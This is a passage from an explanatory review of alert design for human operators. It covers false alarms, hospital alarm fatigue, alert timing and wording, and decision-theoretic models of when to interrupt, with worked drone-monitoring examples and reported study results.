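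False alerts can also cancel the benefit of an early warning. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, asked drivers to spot hazards in dashcam videos. When every video contained a hazard, beeps half a second before it began helped drivers respond about 0.4 seconds sooner than without them. Beeps as the hazard began helped too, but less.

In a second experiment, half of the videos contained no hazard. Beeps at the start of a hazard no longer helped, even in the group that heard four true beeps out of every five. The drivers were already about 93% accurate and had nothing else to do, so there was little room for improvement. Song and Wolfe note that in some earlier studies where false alerts did little harm, each driver had been exposed to eight or fewer, while their own participants heard at least 20.

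These results may differ partly because some operators can check an alert more easily than others. A controller can look at the radar and a driver at the road, so both can dismiss a false alert quickly, but they also need alerts less. The gauge in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues was hard to read, and false alerts did more harm there. A nurse may have to walk down a corridor to find out whether an alarm is real.

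### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue is a loss of responsiveness in staff who hear too many alarms. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) looked for it by filming 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. The rest included faulty readings, technical faults, and readings that crossed a limit but required no action. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the general ward.

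The researchers then measured how long nurses took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
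|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower in the highest group than in the lowest. On the ward, the median differed little between these groups, but the slowest responses were much slower in the highest group. The highest groups contain only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, so the exact figures are uncertain.

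The study does not prove that the earlier alarms caused the delays. A patient whose monitor alarms 80 times in two hours may also create more work for the nurse, and the sample was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness. A nurse may also have learned that a particular child's sensor keeps slipping, in which case a slow response is partly a reasonable judgement.

Nurses can have strong reasons to wait before responding to an alarm. In a larger follow-up, only 50 of 11,745 alarms on a children's ward were actionable, and nurses took an adjusted median of 10.4 minutes to respond, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. A nurse who went to every alarm would make about 235 visits for each actionable one. A nurse who ignored every alarm would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss all 50 that needed action.

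Staff can still respond quickly to the most serious alarms when alarms are frequent, if the system marks the serious ones clearly. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms per hour added one second to the median for severe alarms, while only about five extra alarms per hour added a second for less severe ones.

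The equipment may explain part of the difference between the two medians. A less severe alarm stops sounding by itself if the reading returns to normal, but staff have to silence a severe one at the bedside. Johansson and colleagues also could not tell which alarms were false. Still, the result is similar to the pipeline experiments, in which operators under pressure gave up time on low-priority alarms first.

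The same problem occurs with monitors used outside intensive care. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some hospitals had disabled the alarms or avoided using them because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses.

### Reminders that repeat themselves

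A correct alert can also become a burden when it is repeated. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians' record system gave almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. For the typical clinician, 26% of the reminders repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

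The researchers compared two explanations for why clinicians override alerts. One was overload, in which people receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, in which people gradually stop responding to a familiar alert.

The results fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and a further 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference to acceptance.

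These differences are between clinicians, so they do not prove that removing repeats would raise acceptance. Acceptance meant only that the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested orders, and a clinician who dismissed a reminder may have had a good reason. Ancker and colleagues mention another study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation may affect some alerts and not others.

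Repeated alerts are an obvious first thing to cut from a drone dashboard. If the operator has read that drone 3's battery is low and has planned a landing, a second identical alert helps only if the battery is draining faster than expected or the operator has forgotten the plan.

Timing can make even a new alert seem needless. In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another reason.

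### Waiting before sounding the alarm

Many false alarms last only a few seconds, so a system can remove them by waiting to see whether the problem persists. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit*, estimated the benefit of such a delay. An observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of patients on ventilators and recorded 1,214 alarms, about six an hour. Staff acted on 23% of them within five minutes. Half of the alarms lasted 17 seconds or less, and a third stopped while no staff were in the room.

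From the recorded durations, Görges and colleagues calculated that a 14-second delay would remove 51% of the alarms that staff had not acted on, and a 19-second delay would remove 67%. If every useful alarm lasted longer than 19 seconds, the longer delay would raise the share of useful alarms from 23% to about 48%. Adding automatic detection of routine care, such as washing or moving the patient, would reduce the number of alarms not acted on from 934 to 274. The researchers did not test the delays on patients.

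More recent data suggest that short alarms are still common. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. But a short alarm is not always false. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2021) notes that when an oxygen alarm stopped without anyone silencing it, the monitor's records did not show whether the baby had recovered without help or because a nurse had given more oxygen.

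A delay postpones every real alarm too. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009), a commentary on the intensive care study, suggests that a delay might be safe if alarms for events such as a stopped heart or stopped breathing still sounded at once. A delay can also hide brief problems that recur. If a patient's oxygen level drops for ten seconds every minute, an alarm with a 15-second delay will never sound, even though the pattern may be important.

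A delay is acceptable if there is enough lead time to spare. A 19-second delay adds little when nurses take ten minutes to respond. In the earlier drone estimate, the operator needed 11.3 of the 14 seconds available even with a highlight, so a three-second delay would make the landing command too late. With the highlight-then-tone alert described earlier, the system could show the highlight immediately and delay only the tone.

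### What silence tells the operator

An operator who expects an alert for every problem also gets information from the absence of one. In the base-rate example, only 16% of the alerts are true, but 5 of the 9,410 silent periods are critical. The chance of a critical event is about 1 in 1,900 during a silent period, compared with 1 in 100 overall, so an operator can reasonably use silent periods for other work.

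*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes an experiment in which removing an alert took this reassurance away. Remote operators oversaw automated vehicles on a display that showed a timer for any vehicle that had stopped. A visual alert appeared ten seconds after the vehicle stopped. When the researchers sometimes removed the alert, operators became more likely to intervene. The researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help.

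The researchers think people feel pressure to act, and that clear information about the vehicle's state reassures them that doing nothing can be right. The alert may also have given operators a rule for how long to wait. Without the alert, they had to decide when a stop had lasted too long, and some may have stepped in while the vehicle was only waiting for a gap in traffic.

It is dangerous to be reassured by silence if the alerting system has failed, because a broken detector is silent too. A timer or another sign that keeps updating shows the operator, without an alert, that the system is still working. In the experiments by Dixon and Wiczorek, frequent false alerts made people distrust silence that was usually or always correct, so an operator who receives too many may keep checking drones that are safe.

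## How much should an alert say when time is short?

A spoken alert takes time, and the system can't play another until it ends. The extra words can be worth the time. In the drone take-over experiment, people chose the right response more often when the highlights came with a sentence explaining the request. But if drones 2 and 4 get into trouble at the same time, a longer alert about drone 2 delays the alert about drone 4.

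### From the first word to the response

Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025), in *Timing the Message*, modelled what happens between the start of a spoken message and the listener's response. They describe each message by its topic and by two lengths, both counted in words. The first, k, is how many words the listener must hear before knowing what to do, and the second, l, is the length of the whole message. After those k words comes a reaction delay, and then the listener acts for a certain follow-through time. At about 0.3 seconds a word,

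time until the response begins = 0.3 s × k + reaction delay.

A long message need not delay the response if the instruction comes first, because the formula does not include total length. "Land drone two, strong wind ahead" and "Strong wind ahead, land drone two" both last 1.8 seconds. With a reaction delay of 0.6 seconds, the operator starts to respond after 1.5 seconds to the first and 2.4 seconds to the second. Hsu and colleagues prefer the instruction first when time is short. They suggest that giving the reason first when there is time to spare can make the instruction more credible.

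To test the model, the researchers trained programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The programs learned when to speak, what to speak about and how much to say. In one simulation, a pilot landed a spacecraft among danger zones that only the program could see. In another, a driver on a motorway wrongly expected merging cars to give way.

| Delays the program allowed for | Success in piloting | Success in driving |
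|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 28% |
| Speaking time | 94% | 87% |
| Speaking time and reaction delay | 97% | 93% |

Nearly all of the gain came from allowing for speaking time. The further gain from allowing for the reaction delay was no larger than the variation between training runs.

The listeners in these tests were simulated. They obeyed each message after a delay the researchers set, and a language model estimated the word at which each message became clear. The success rates therefore show how much ignoring delays would reduce success if people behaved like the simulated listeners. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tested this with real listeners.

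The piloting task also required very fast reactions. Success stayed above 90% with reaction delays of up to two words, or 0.6 seconds. At three words, or 0.9 seconds, it fell to 11%, even for a program trained with that delay. An operator who needs several seconds to understand a problem would be too slow for this task, regardless of the program's message.

Longer messages helped in driving, where instructions such as "Speed up for 5 seconds" led to 97% success, compared with 93% for bare commands. The researchers built in this advantage by assuming that drivers follow a more detailed instruction for longer. In piloting, the situation changed too quickly for sustained actions to be useful, and both kinds of message led to 97% success.

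In a third simulation, set in a kitchen, a single message both prompted an action and described the situation. On hearing "Go down, all stations occupied", the simulated cook started to move after two words and learned about the stations after five. If a system cut such a message short to announce something more urgent, the listener could still act in time but would know less about the situation.

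### Leaving out what the operator already knows

A system can also save time with an underspecified alert, which names only part of a problem and leaves the operator to infer the rest. "Battery low" may be enough for an operator who expects drone 3's battery to fail, but an operator who doesn't expect this has to check the batteries of all four drones.

The Rational Speech Act model is a mathematical account of how people choose and interpret such messages. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe a speaker who weighs what the listener will infer against the cost of speaking:

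S(message | meaning) ∝ exp(α × (log L(meaning | message) − C(message))).

Here S is the probability that the speaker chooses a message, and L is the probability that the listener infers the intended meaning from it. C is the message's cost, such as its length, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A listener who reasons about the speaker combines the speaker's likely choices with prior expectations, P(meaning):

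L(meaning | message) ∝ S(message | meaning) × P(meaning).

To avoid circularity, the calculation starts with a listener who takes every word literally. Suppose there are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may use only one word. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a 50% chance, while one who hears "circle" is certain the speaker means the blue circle. If all words take equal effort and α is 1, a speaker who means the blue circle will say "circle" two times out of three and "blue" one time out of three. A speaker who means the blue square will say "blue" half the time, because "square" is just as ambiguous. A listener who works this out and hears "blue" gives the blue square a 60% chance (1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3)).

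How much an alert should say depends on what the operator already expects. Suppose an alert's value is the log of the probability that the operator gives to the correct battery after hearing it, minus a penalty of 0.9 for "drone 3, battery low" or 0.6 for "battery low". The full alert leaves no doubt, so its value is log 1 − 0.9 = −0.9 for every operator. An operator who expects trouble with drone 3 might hear the short alert and think there is an 85% chance that it refers to drone 3. The short alert's value is then log 0.85 − 0.6 = −0.76, so it is better for this operator. For an operator who considers all four batteries equally likely, its value is log 0.25 − 0.6 = −1.99, so the full alert is much better.

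### Planning several alerts together

The basic model covers the choice of one message about one given meaning, in a world that does not change. An alerting system also has to decide which problem to mention first, and each alert limits what it can say later. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to sequences of alerts.

Their simulation has four drones with six readings each and runs for seven time steps. An alert takes three steps if it names both the drone and the reading, two if it names only the reading, and one if it is just a beep. No other alert can start during that time. In an appendix to an earlier version, Das, Duff and colleagues (2025) explain that they used this rule instead of the cost C because the value of an alert varied too much between scenarios for them to find a reliable scale for the cost.

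The planner, as the program is called in later work, estimates how each alert would change the operator's beliefs. Its rule for the probability that the operator gives to a reading's true value is

new belief = a + (1 − a) × old belief,

where a is the share of attention that the alert draws to that reading. If the operator gave the true wind speed a 20% chance, an alert with a = 0.85 raises this to 88%, and a vaguer one with a = 0.25 raises it to 40%. The planner adds up these probabilities for all critical readings at every step, compares all possible sequences of alerts, and picks the one with the highest total.

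In one scenario, four readings became critical in four successive steps: drone 1's battery, then drone 2's rotor, altitude and distance from a no-fly zone. A simpler version of the planner, which looked only one step ahead and ignored what the operator knew, announced "drone 1 battery" and "drone 2 altitude" in full and had time left only for a beep. The full planner shortened these two alerts to "battery" and "altitude", because the operator knew more about those problems, and used the saved time to announce "drone 2 rotor". Its total was 19.1, compared with 13.7 for the simpler version.

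Across 800 simulated scenarios, the full planner did better than versions that lacked either the planning or the model of the operator. Its advantage was largest when many problems arose close together, and the operator model helped most when the operator already knew much about them. The operators were also simulated, and the planner had perfect information about their beliefs and how every reading would change.

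In crowded scenarios, the planner sometimes gave an alert before a reading had become critical. The researchers had rejected an earlier scoring rule partly because it encouraged such alerts, which they considered untruthful and thought could damage operators' trust. The final rule apparently did not eliminate them. An early alert can be honest if its wording makes clear that the problem is only approaching, but an alert that reads "drone 4 altitude" doesn't make that clear.

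### Will people complete a machine's message?

The planner relies on operators to fill in what it leaves out, and people may be less willing to do this for a machine. In *Capable but not cooperative?* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2024), 40 people played a game much like the one with the coloured shapes. They were told that ChatGPT had written the messages, and they divided 100 points among three objects according to how likely they thought each was to be the one meant.

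When a message fitted two objects, participants gave an average of 60 points to the one a cooperative speaker would have meant. A listener who took the words literally would have given it 50. In an earlier experiment with the same game, people gave it 71 points when they thought the speaker was an adult and 57 when they thought it was a four-year-old. Yet most participants in the ChatGPT group rated the program as very capable of the necessary reasoning. They had little experience with ChatGPT in 2024, so people who use such programs every day might respond differently.

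Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested the planner itself on people in a monitoring game called DroneWorld. They registered their predictions and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They recruited 120 people online and excluded six for poor data, leaving 114.

Each participant watched a grid of 24 numbers, six for each of four drones, and had to click any number that became critical. The numbers changed every 2.25 seconds, for seven rounds. Nothing lit up, so participants could find a problem only by reading the numbers or understanding a spoken alert. Everyone played the same 20 scenes, each with three or four problems, and received no feedback.

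A briefing before each scene named some of the coming problems. In ten scenes the briefings named 26 of the 35 problems, and in the other ten they named 10 of 35. Before and after each scene, participants marked whether they thought each reading was critical ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). Judging by the marks made before the scene, they remembered the briefing about nine times out of ten.

The planner chose the alerts for 58 participants. The other 56 had a baseline assistant that announced each problem in full, in the order they arose, and beeped if too little time was left for another full alert. Both assistants used the same vocabulary and had the same seven rounds to speak in. The researchers fixed the alerts for each scene beforehand, so the planner adapted to the briefing and not to what a participant noticed during the scene.

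### One scene, round by round

In one scene, the briefing mentioned only the coming problem with drone 2's rotor, but three other problems also arose. The table shows when each alert began and which rounds it occupied.

| Round | New problems | Planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone 2 rotor, drone 3 rotor | "Rotor" | "Drone 2, rotor" |
| 2 | – | (occupied) | (occupied) |
| 3 | Drone 4 wind speed, drone 4 distance | "Drone 4, distance" | (occupied) |
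| 4 | – | (occupied) | "Drone 3, rotor" |
| 5 | – | (occupied) | (occupied) |
| 6 | – | "Wind speed" | (occupied) |
| 7 | – | (occupied) | Beep |

The baseline used its first three rounds to repeat the briefing and never mentioned drone 4. The planner covered both rotors with one short alert, which left time for both of drone 4's problems. However, its wind speed alert came three rounds, or almost seven seconds, after the wind became critical. The word "rotor" is also risky, because a participant who expects trouble with drone 2 may click its rotor and not look at drone 3.

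Speaking time was scarce partly because of a rule of the game. A full alert occupied three rounds, or 6.75 seconds, although the recordings of full alerts lasted only 2.8 seconds on average. Four recordings played one after another would have taken about 11 seconds and fit within the seven rounds, which lasted almost 16. The rule gave participants time to find and click each reading before the next alert. But a baseline that could start a new alert as soon as the last one finished would have missed fewer problems, and the planner's advantage would probably have been smaller.

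### Catching more problems

Participants caught more problems with the planner, and almost all of the improvement came in scenes where the briefing had told them little.

| Result | Planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems caught when the briefing covered most of them | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems caught when the briefing covered few of them | 86.0% | 74.5% |
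| Problems caught that arose in round 4 or 5 | 89.5% | 47.3% |
| Unbriefed problems that received an alert | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Problems with neither a briefing nor an alert | 2.9% | 29.9% |

The difference of 3.3 percentage points after the fuller briefings could be due to chance, but the difference of 11.5 points after the sparse ones is very unlikely to be. With the planner, participants were better at telling critical readings from harmless ones, and did not simply click more often.

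The planner and the baseline differed most on problems that arose in round 4 or 5. The baseline gave no alerts for these because it had already committed its time to earlier problems, while the planner gave alerts for 83% of them. The planner could save time for late problems because it had advance information about them, which a system overseeing real drones often would not have.

Participants also responded sooner with the planner. In scenes with sparse briefings, the typical time from the start of a problem to the correct click was about 0.55 seconds shorter than with the baseline. In scenes with fuller briefings, the difference was only 0.05 seconds and could easily be due to chance.

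With the baseline, people caught about eight percentage points more problems after a fuller briefing, but with the planner the briefing made no detectable difference. A likely reason is that the planner told people most of what a sparse briefing had left out. Das, Demberg and Feit had predicted the opposite, that fuller briefings would help people more with the planner than with the baseline. In the simulations, too, modelling the operator had helped most when the operator knew a lot.

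Das, Demberg and Feit do not attribute the improvement to underspecified alerts alone, because the two assistants also differed in which problems they mentioned and when. Judging by the list of alerts, the choice of problems seems to have mattered more than the wording. In the scenes with fuller briefings, 15 of the planner's 26 alerts were underspecified, not counting beeps. In the ten scenes with sparse briefings, where the planner helped most, only 6 of 23 were. In seven of those ten, the planner used no shortened wording and mainly gave full alerts about problems that the briefing had left out.

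A third assistant that chose problems as the planner does, but always named them in full, could separate these effects. If people did nearly as well with it as with the planner, a designer could get most of the benefit by leaving out needless alerts, without asking operators to interpret incomplete ones.

### How well people understood the short alerts

Participants had little trouble with the underspecified alerts. Their first click after one was correct 93% of the time, compared with 29% for picking at random among the readings the alert could refer to. By the end of the scene, they had clicked a correct reading after 95.3% of underspecified alerts and 97.9% of full ones.

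Participants may not always have used what they knew from the briefing to get these results. A person who hears "battery low" can read four battery levels and click the lowest, which is much easier than searching all 24 numbers. But prior beliefs also played a part. Among the readings that an alert could mean, each step up in a participant's earlier rating, such as from "no" to "maybe", raised the odds of a first click by 58%, after allowing for the number on the screen.

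The short alerts saved some time for the problem they announced:

| | Full alert | Underspecified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the recording | 2.85 s | 1.70 s |
| Correct click, measured from the start of the alert | – | 0.52 s sooner |
| Correct click, measured from the end of the alert | – | 0.62 s later |

The shorter wording saved about 1.15 seconds of speech, but participants spent a little over half of that time working out what the alert meant. About three in ten alerts of either kind led to a correct click before the voice had finished, so people often acted as soon as they had heard enough, as Hsu and colleagues assume in their model. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the planner tended to shorten alerts about problems people already expected. In a registered analysis that adjusted for features of the scenes, people did not respond reliably faster to either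 kind of alert.

The half second gained by shortening one alert is small, and it came with a slightly higher chance of failure. If no other problem is waiting, the operator is usually better off with the full wording. A short alert helps more when another problem is waiting, because the next alert can start a second or more earlier.

Participants had more difficulty with alerts that could refer to several critical readings. When there were two such readings, they found both 70% of the time. A participant who heard "rotor" might, for example, click only drone 2 and miss the other problem. But an alert that named one problem in full would have given no information about the other, so the vague alert could still help overall. A system that detects two failing rotors could avoid most of the ambiguity by announcing "two rotors", which would take little longer.

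### Did the short alerts feel harder?

The ratings did not show the fatigue or frustration that Das, Demberg and Feit expected people to feel when working out incomplete alerts. Participants rated the planner's version of the task as slightly less mentally demanding on average, but the difference could be due to chance, and the plausible range includes a small increase in demand. Frustration did not differ reliably either.

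Participants called the planner helpful in 93% of scenes and the baseline helpful in 84%. The baseline's ratings fell over the session. Participants also agreed more strongly that the planner had told them what they needed to know, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked.

In the planner group, one participant enjoyed working out the answers, while another wrote, "I feel that only partly providing an answer slowed me down." Each session lasted about 40 minutes, so the ratings cannot show how operators would feel about incomplete alerts after months of work.

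### If the system is wrong about what the operator knows

In DroneWorld, the researchers wrote the briefings themselves, so the planner's estimate of what each participant knew was correct except when a participant occasionally forgot a briefing. A real system would have to estimate what an operator knows from signals such as gaze and past actions, and it would sometimes be wrong.

If the system wrongly assumes that the operator knows about a problem, omitting the alert could do more harm than shortening it. An operator who hears an unexpected "battery low" can still check four numbers, but one who hears nothing may not look at all. In DroneWorld, the planner gave no alert for 45% of the problems that the briefing had covered, compared with 25% for the baseline. This was safe only as long as participants remembered the briefing or noticed the numbers. When the system is unsure what the operator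 knows, a short alert is therefore a safer way to save time than silence.

### Better actions without better beliefs

With the planner, participants caught more problems, but they did not reliably know more about the scene afterwards. Das, Demberg and Feit had predicted that the planner would make participants' beliefs more accurate. They scored each participant's final marks by their squared error against the readings that had actually become critical, with 0 being a perfect score. The average error was about 0.29. It was 0.02 lower with the planner, with a plausible range from 0.09 lower to 0.05 higher, so the planner may have made beliefs somewhat more accurate, slightly less accurate, or neither.

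As with detection, the fuller briefings improved people's final beliefs more with the baseline than with the planner. Beliefs also became more accurate over the session in both groups, and did so faster with the planner. The researchers did not preregister their analysis of this trend, so the trend needs a new test.

Das, Demberg and Feit offer two explanations for the gap between action and belief. Participants may have understood each problem well enough to click it, then forgotten it or been unable to recall it when the next one appeared. One participant in the planner group wrote that each problem "was forgotten as the next came up". Alternatively, the planner may have helped people act on single problems but not form a fuller picture of the scene. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it measured beliefs only before and after each scene.

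As with SAGAT, the questions came when the numbers were no longer in view, so they tested memory as well as awareness. People may have forgotten the fuller picture or never formed it. Forgetting would be less worrying for an operator who can look at the display again. But people who never formed the fuller picture would be poorly prepared for whatever happened next, even with the display in front of them. To tell which happened, the researchers suggest asking about a problem immediately after the click and again at the end of the scene. If people already do badly on the first question, they clicked with little understanding of the problem.

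The questions also covered only part of situation awareness. They tested whether participants knew which readings had become critical, which is mainly a matter of perception, but not whether they knew why a drone was in trouble or which one would be next. A participant could have had a perfect score without understanding that strong wind at drone 4 might soon reach drone 2. The error score left out readings that had stayed normal.

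Whether an operator needs to remember an alert depends on what they have to do after responding. If the only task is to land a drone before its battery runs out, the operator may safely forget the battery once the drone has landed. But an operator who must brief a colleague at the end of a shift, or explain later why two drones landed early, needs to remember what happened. A planner that counts only timely responses would not help with this. It could use quieter moments to send details that the urgent alerts left out, such as "Drones 2 and 3 landed with rotor faults. Drone 4 is still in strong wind."

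## How can an interface calculate whether an alert is worth giving?

An alert can save a drone, but it can also interrupt an operator who was about to notice the problem anyway. An interface can weigh these possibilities by giving each one a probability and a cost. The basic rule is to alert when

expected loss if the operator does not know > cost of interrupting.

Suppose losing a drone counts as 1,000 points. A wind warning has a 16% chance of being true, as in the earlier base-rate example, and the operator misses a quarter of such problems without help. If the operator always notices the alert, it prevents an expected loss of 0.16 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 40 points. That justifies an interruption that does 10 points of harm, but not one that does 60 because the operator is guiding drone 4 around a crane. The expected benefit is smaller when the detector is less reliable or the operator is more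 attentive, so the rule discourages both false and needless alerts.

### Weighing delay against interruption

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out a version of this rule for email at Microsoft Research. A program cannot see what a person is concentrating on, so theirs estimated the probability of several states of attention, such as writing, browsing or talking. Its clues were the person's calendar, the sounds in the room, and the use of the keyboard and mouse. The expected cost of an alert is an average over these states:

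cost of alerting = Σ p(state) × cost of an alert in that state.

A delay also has a cost. Each message belongs to a class, such as urgent or ordinary, and loses value at a steady rate until the person reads it. The program estimates how likely each class is from the wording, the sender and similar features:

loss per second = Σ p(class) × loss per second in that class.

Even without an alert, the person would look at the message eventually, so the alert saves only the time until then:

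net value = (time until the person would look anyway × loss per second) − cost of alerting.

Suppose a changed reading on drone 3 has a 20% chance of being urgent. Each second that the operator doesn't see it loses 5 points if it is urgent and 0.1 points if it isn't, so the expected loss is 1.08 points per second. Giving an alert subtracts 2.5 points. If the operator would not otherwise look at drone 3 for another ten seconds, the alert's net value is 10.8 − 2.5 = 8.3 points. If the operator would look after two seconds, the net value is 2.16 − 2.5 = −0.34 points, so it is better not to give the alert.

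The assumption that loss grows steadily with delay suits email better than emergencies. If an operator needs 16 seconds to respond, a five-second delay may do no harm when a drone has 40 seconds left, but it leaves too little time when the drone has 17. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel note that the loss need not grow steadily, but the simple formula above does not apply in those cases.

An interface can also calculate the value of combining alerts. If three alerts each bring 2 points of benefit and 2.5 points of harm, none is worth giving alone. A single alert that covers all three brings 6 points of benefit and may do only 4 points of harm. However, adding up the benefits assumes that the messages are independent. When one weak pump sets off eight alarms, the second to eighth alarms add much less than the first, so the sum overstates the benefit of a combined alert.

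To test the system's estimates of urgency, one of the researchers scored 200 emails by hand, and these scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the program's. The result is good for one person's inbox, but it does not show that people who received the alerts worked better. The same rule has since appeared in other fields. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) proposes it for AI programming assistants, which must include silence among the options they compare.

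### How long should an alert wait?

An alert that is not worth giving now may be worth giving in half a minute, when the operator has passed the crane. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, calculated how long to hold it. Under their policy, the system waits until the person is free or until a set limit, whichever comes first. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy person, f(t) the loss from a delay of t seconds, and g(t) the probability that the person is still busy after t seconds. The expected cost of a limit t is

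W(t) = (c + f(t)) × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × (−g′(s)) ds.

The first part covers a person who stays busy up to the limit and so suffers both the interruption and the full delay. The second covers a person who becomes free earlier, at time s, and suffers only the delay up to then.

The answer becomes simple if a busy person is equally likely to become free in every second, however long they have been busy. If that chance is λ per second, the system should stop waiting when the loss from one more second of delay rises to

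f′(t) = λ × c.

The right-hand side is the expected benefit of waiting one more second, which is the chance that the person becomes free in that second times the loss from interrupting them. The system should wait until the person is free if the loss from delay always grows more slowly than this, and alert at once if it always grows faster.

In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005), Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani recorded 4,803 busy spells among 113 office workers. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and most ended within one or two minutes. In a week of email for two colleagues, holding each message for up to four minutes would have cut the alerts that arrived at busy moments from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other.

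A message that arrives at random is more likely to fall in a long busy spell than in a short one, so the average wait can be longer than the average spell. With busy spells averaging 43 seconds and a standard deviation of 52 seconds, the average wait would be about 53 seconds ((43² + 52²) ÷ (2 × 43)). The researchers instead expected the typical wait to be shorter than the typical busy spell, because a message can arrive partway through one.

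That delay is short for email but long for a drone. In the earlier landing example, the alert about drone 2 could wait 24 seconds at most. Suppose an operator's busy spells also average 43 seconds and end with the same probability in every second. The operator would then become free within the 24 seconds, avoiding an interruption, in only about 43% of cases. In the others, waiting would use up the whole safety margin. A cautious designer would set a shorter limit, which would avoid fewer interruptions.

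Achlioptas and Horvitz call their method a one-shot analysis because it sets the limit once, when the alert arrives. A system that continuously monitored the operator could revise the limit, for example when drone 4 needs longer than expected.

### Information that would change the operator's decision

The loss from not knowing something depends on what the operator would do with the information. Horvitz and Barry examined this in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995) for NASA flight controllers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If an engine developed a fault during a critical burn, the controller had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn, stop it or redirect the fuel. Continuing could destroy the engine, while stopping too soon could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean.

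Horvitz and Barry define the value of revealing a piece of information as

value = expected result of the action chosen with it − expected result of the action chosen without it.

An interface can calculate an alert's value by comparing the action the controller would take with the information to the action they would take without it. A model with access to all the data evaluates both actions. If the information would not change the action, its value is zero. Reading the alert also delays the controller's action, so the value can be negative when the calculation includes reading time.

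Suppose drone 2 is drifting, and the operator will land it whether the cause is wind or a failed rotor. Naming the cause would not improve this decision, and the time spent reading it would do harm. But if the operator should land the drone when a rotor has failed and only fly it lower in strong wind, the cause is worth naming. By this measure, understanding has value only when it improves a decision. Knowing about the wind would also help the operator protect drone 4 a minute later, but that benefit counts only if the calculation includes the later decision.

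Comparing every possible combination of readings takes too long, so the researchers also proposed a shortcut for highlighting. The program assigns each reading a value based on how much worse the decision would be if that reading were hidden, then highlights the readings with the highest values. This can go wrong when two readings carry the same information. If the wind speed and the drone's drift both reveal the danger, hiding either one alone changes nothing, so both receive a value of zero, even though an operator who overlooked both would make the wrong decision.

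### Rules for repeating an alert

Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, found that they could not calculate the value of an alert in their own setting. Their institute, SRI International, built a program to help army commanders follow hundreds of soldiers and vehicles, and adapted it for small teams of robots. Nobody could list every option a commander had in battle, let alone the consequences of each. The researchers also warned that precise numbers from an inaccurate model can create false confidence. They used thresholds and a few levels of priority instead.

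Their scheme separates the value of information from the value of an alert. An alert about important information may not be worth giving if the commander is busy with something more urgent. A reminder can also be valuable when the information is old, for example if a commander learned an hour ago that a bridge was closed and is now sending a unit towards it.

The program kept a history of its alerts to estimate what the commander already knew. It suppressed similar alerts about the same objects for 90 seconds after an alert about an enemy, and for 120 seconds after one about friendly units, such as two that might fire on each other. An alert more than 12 minutes old no longer counted against a new one, because the commander might have forgotten it. To filter out small deviations, the program counted a unit as late only after 30 seconds and as out of position only beyond 150 metres. Users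 could change all of these settings, and a plan could tighten them for a closely coordinated manoeuvre.

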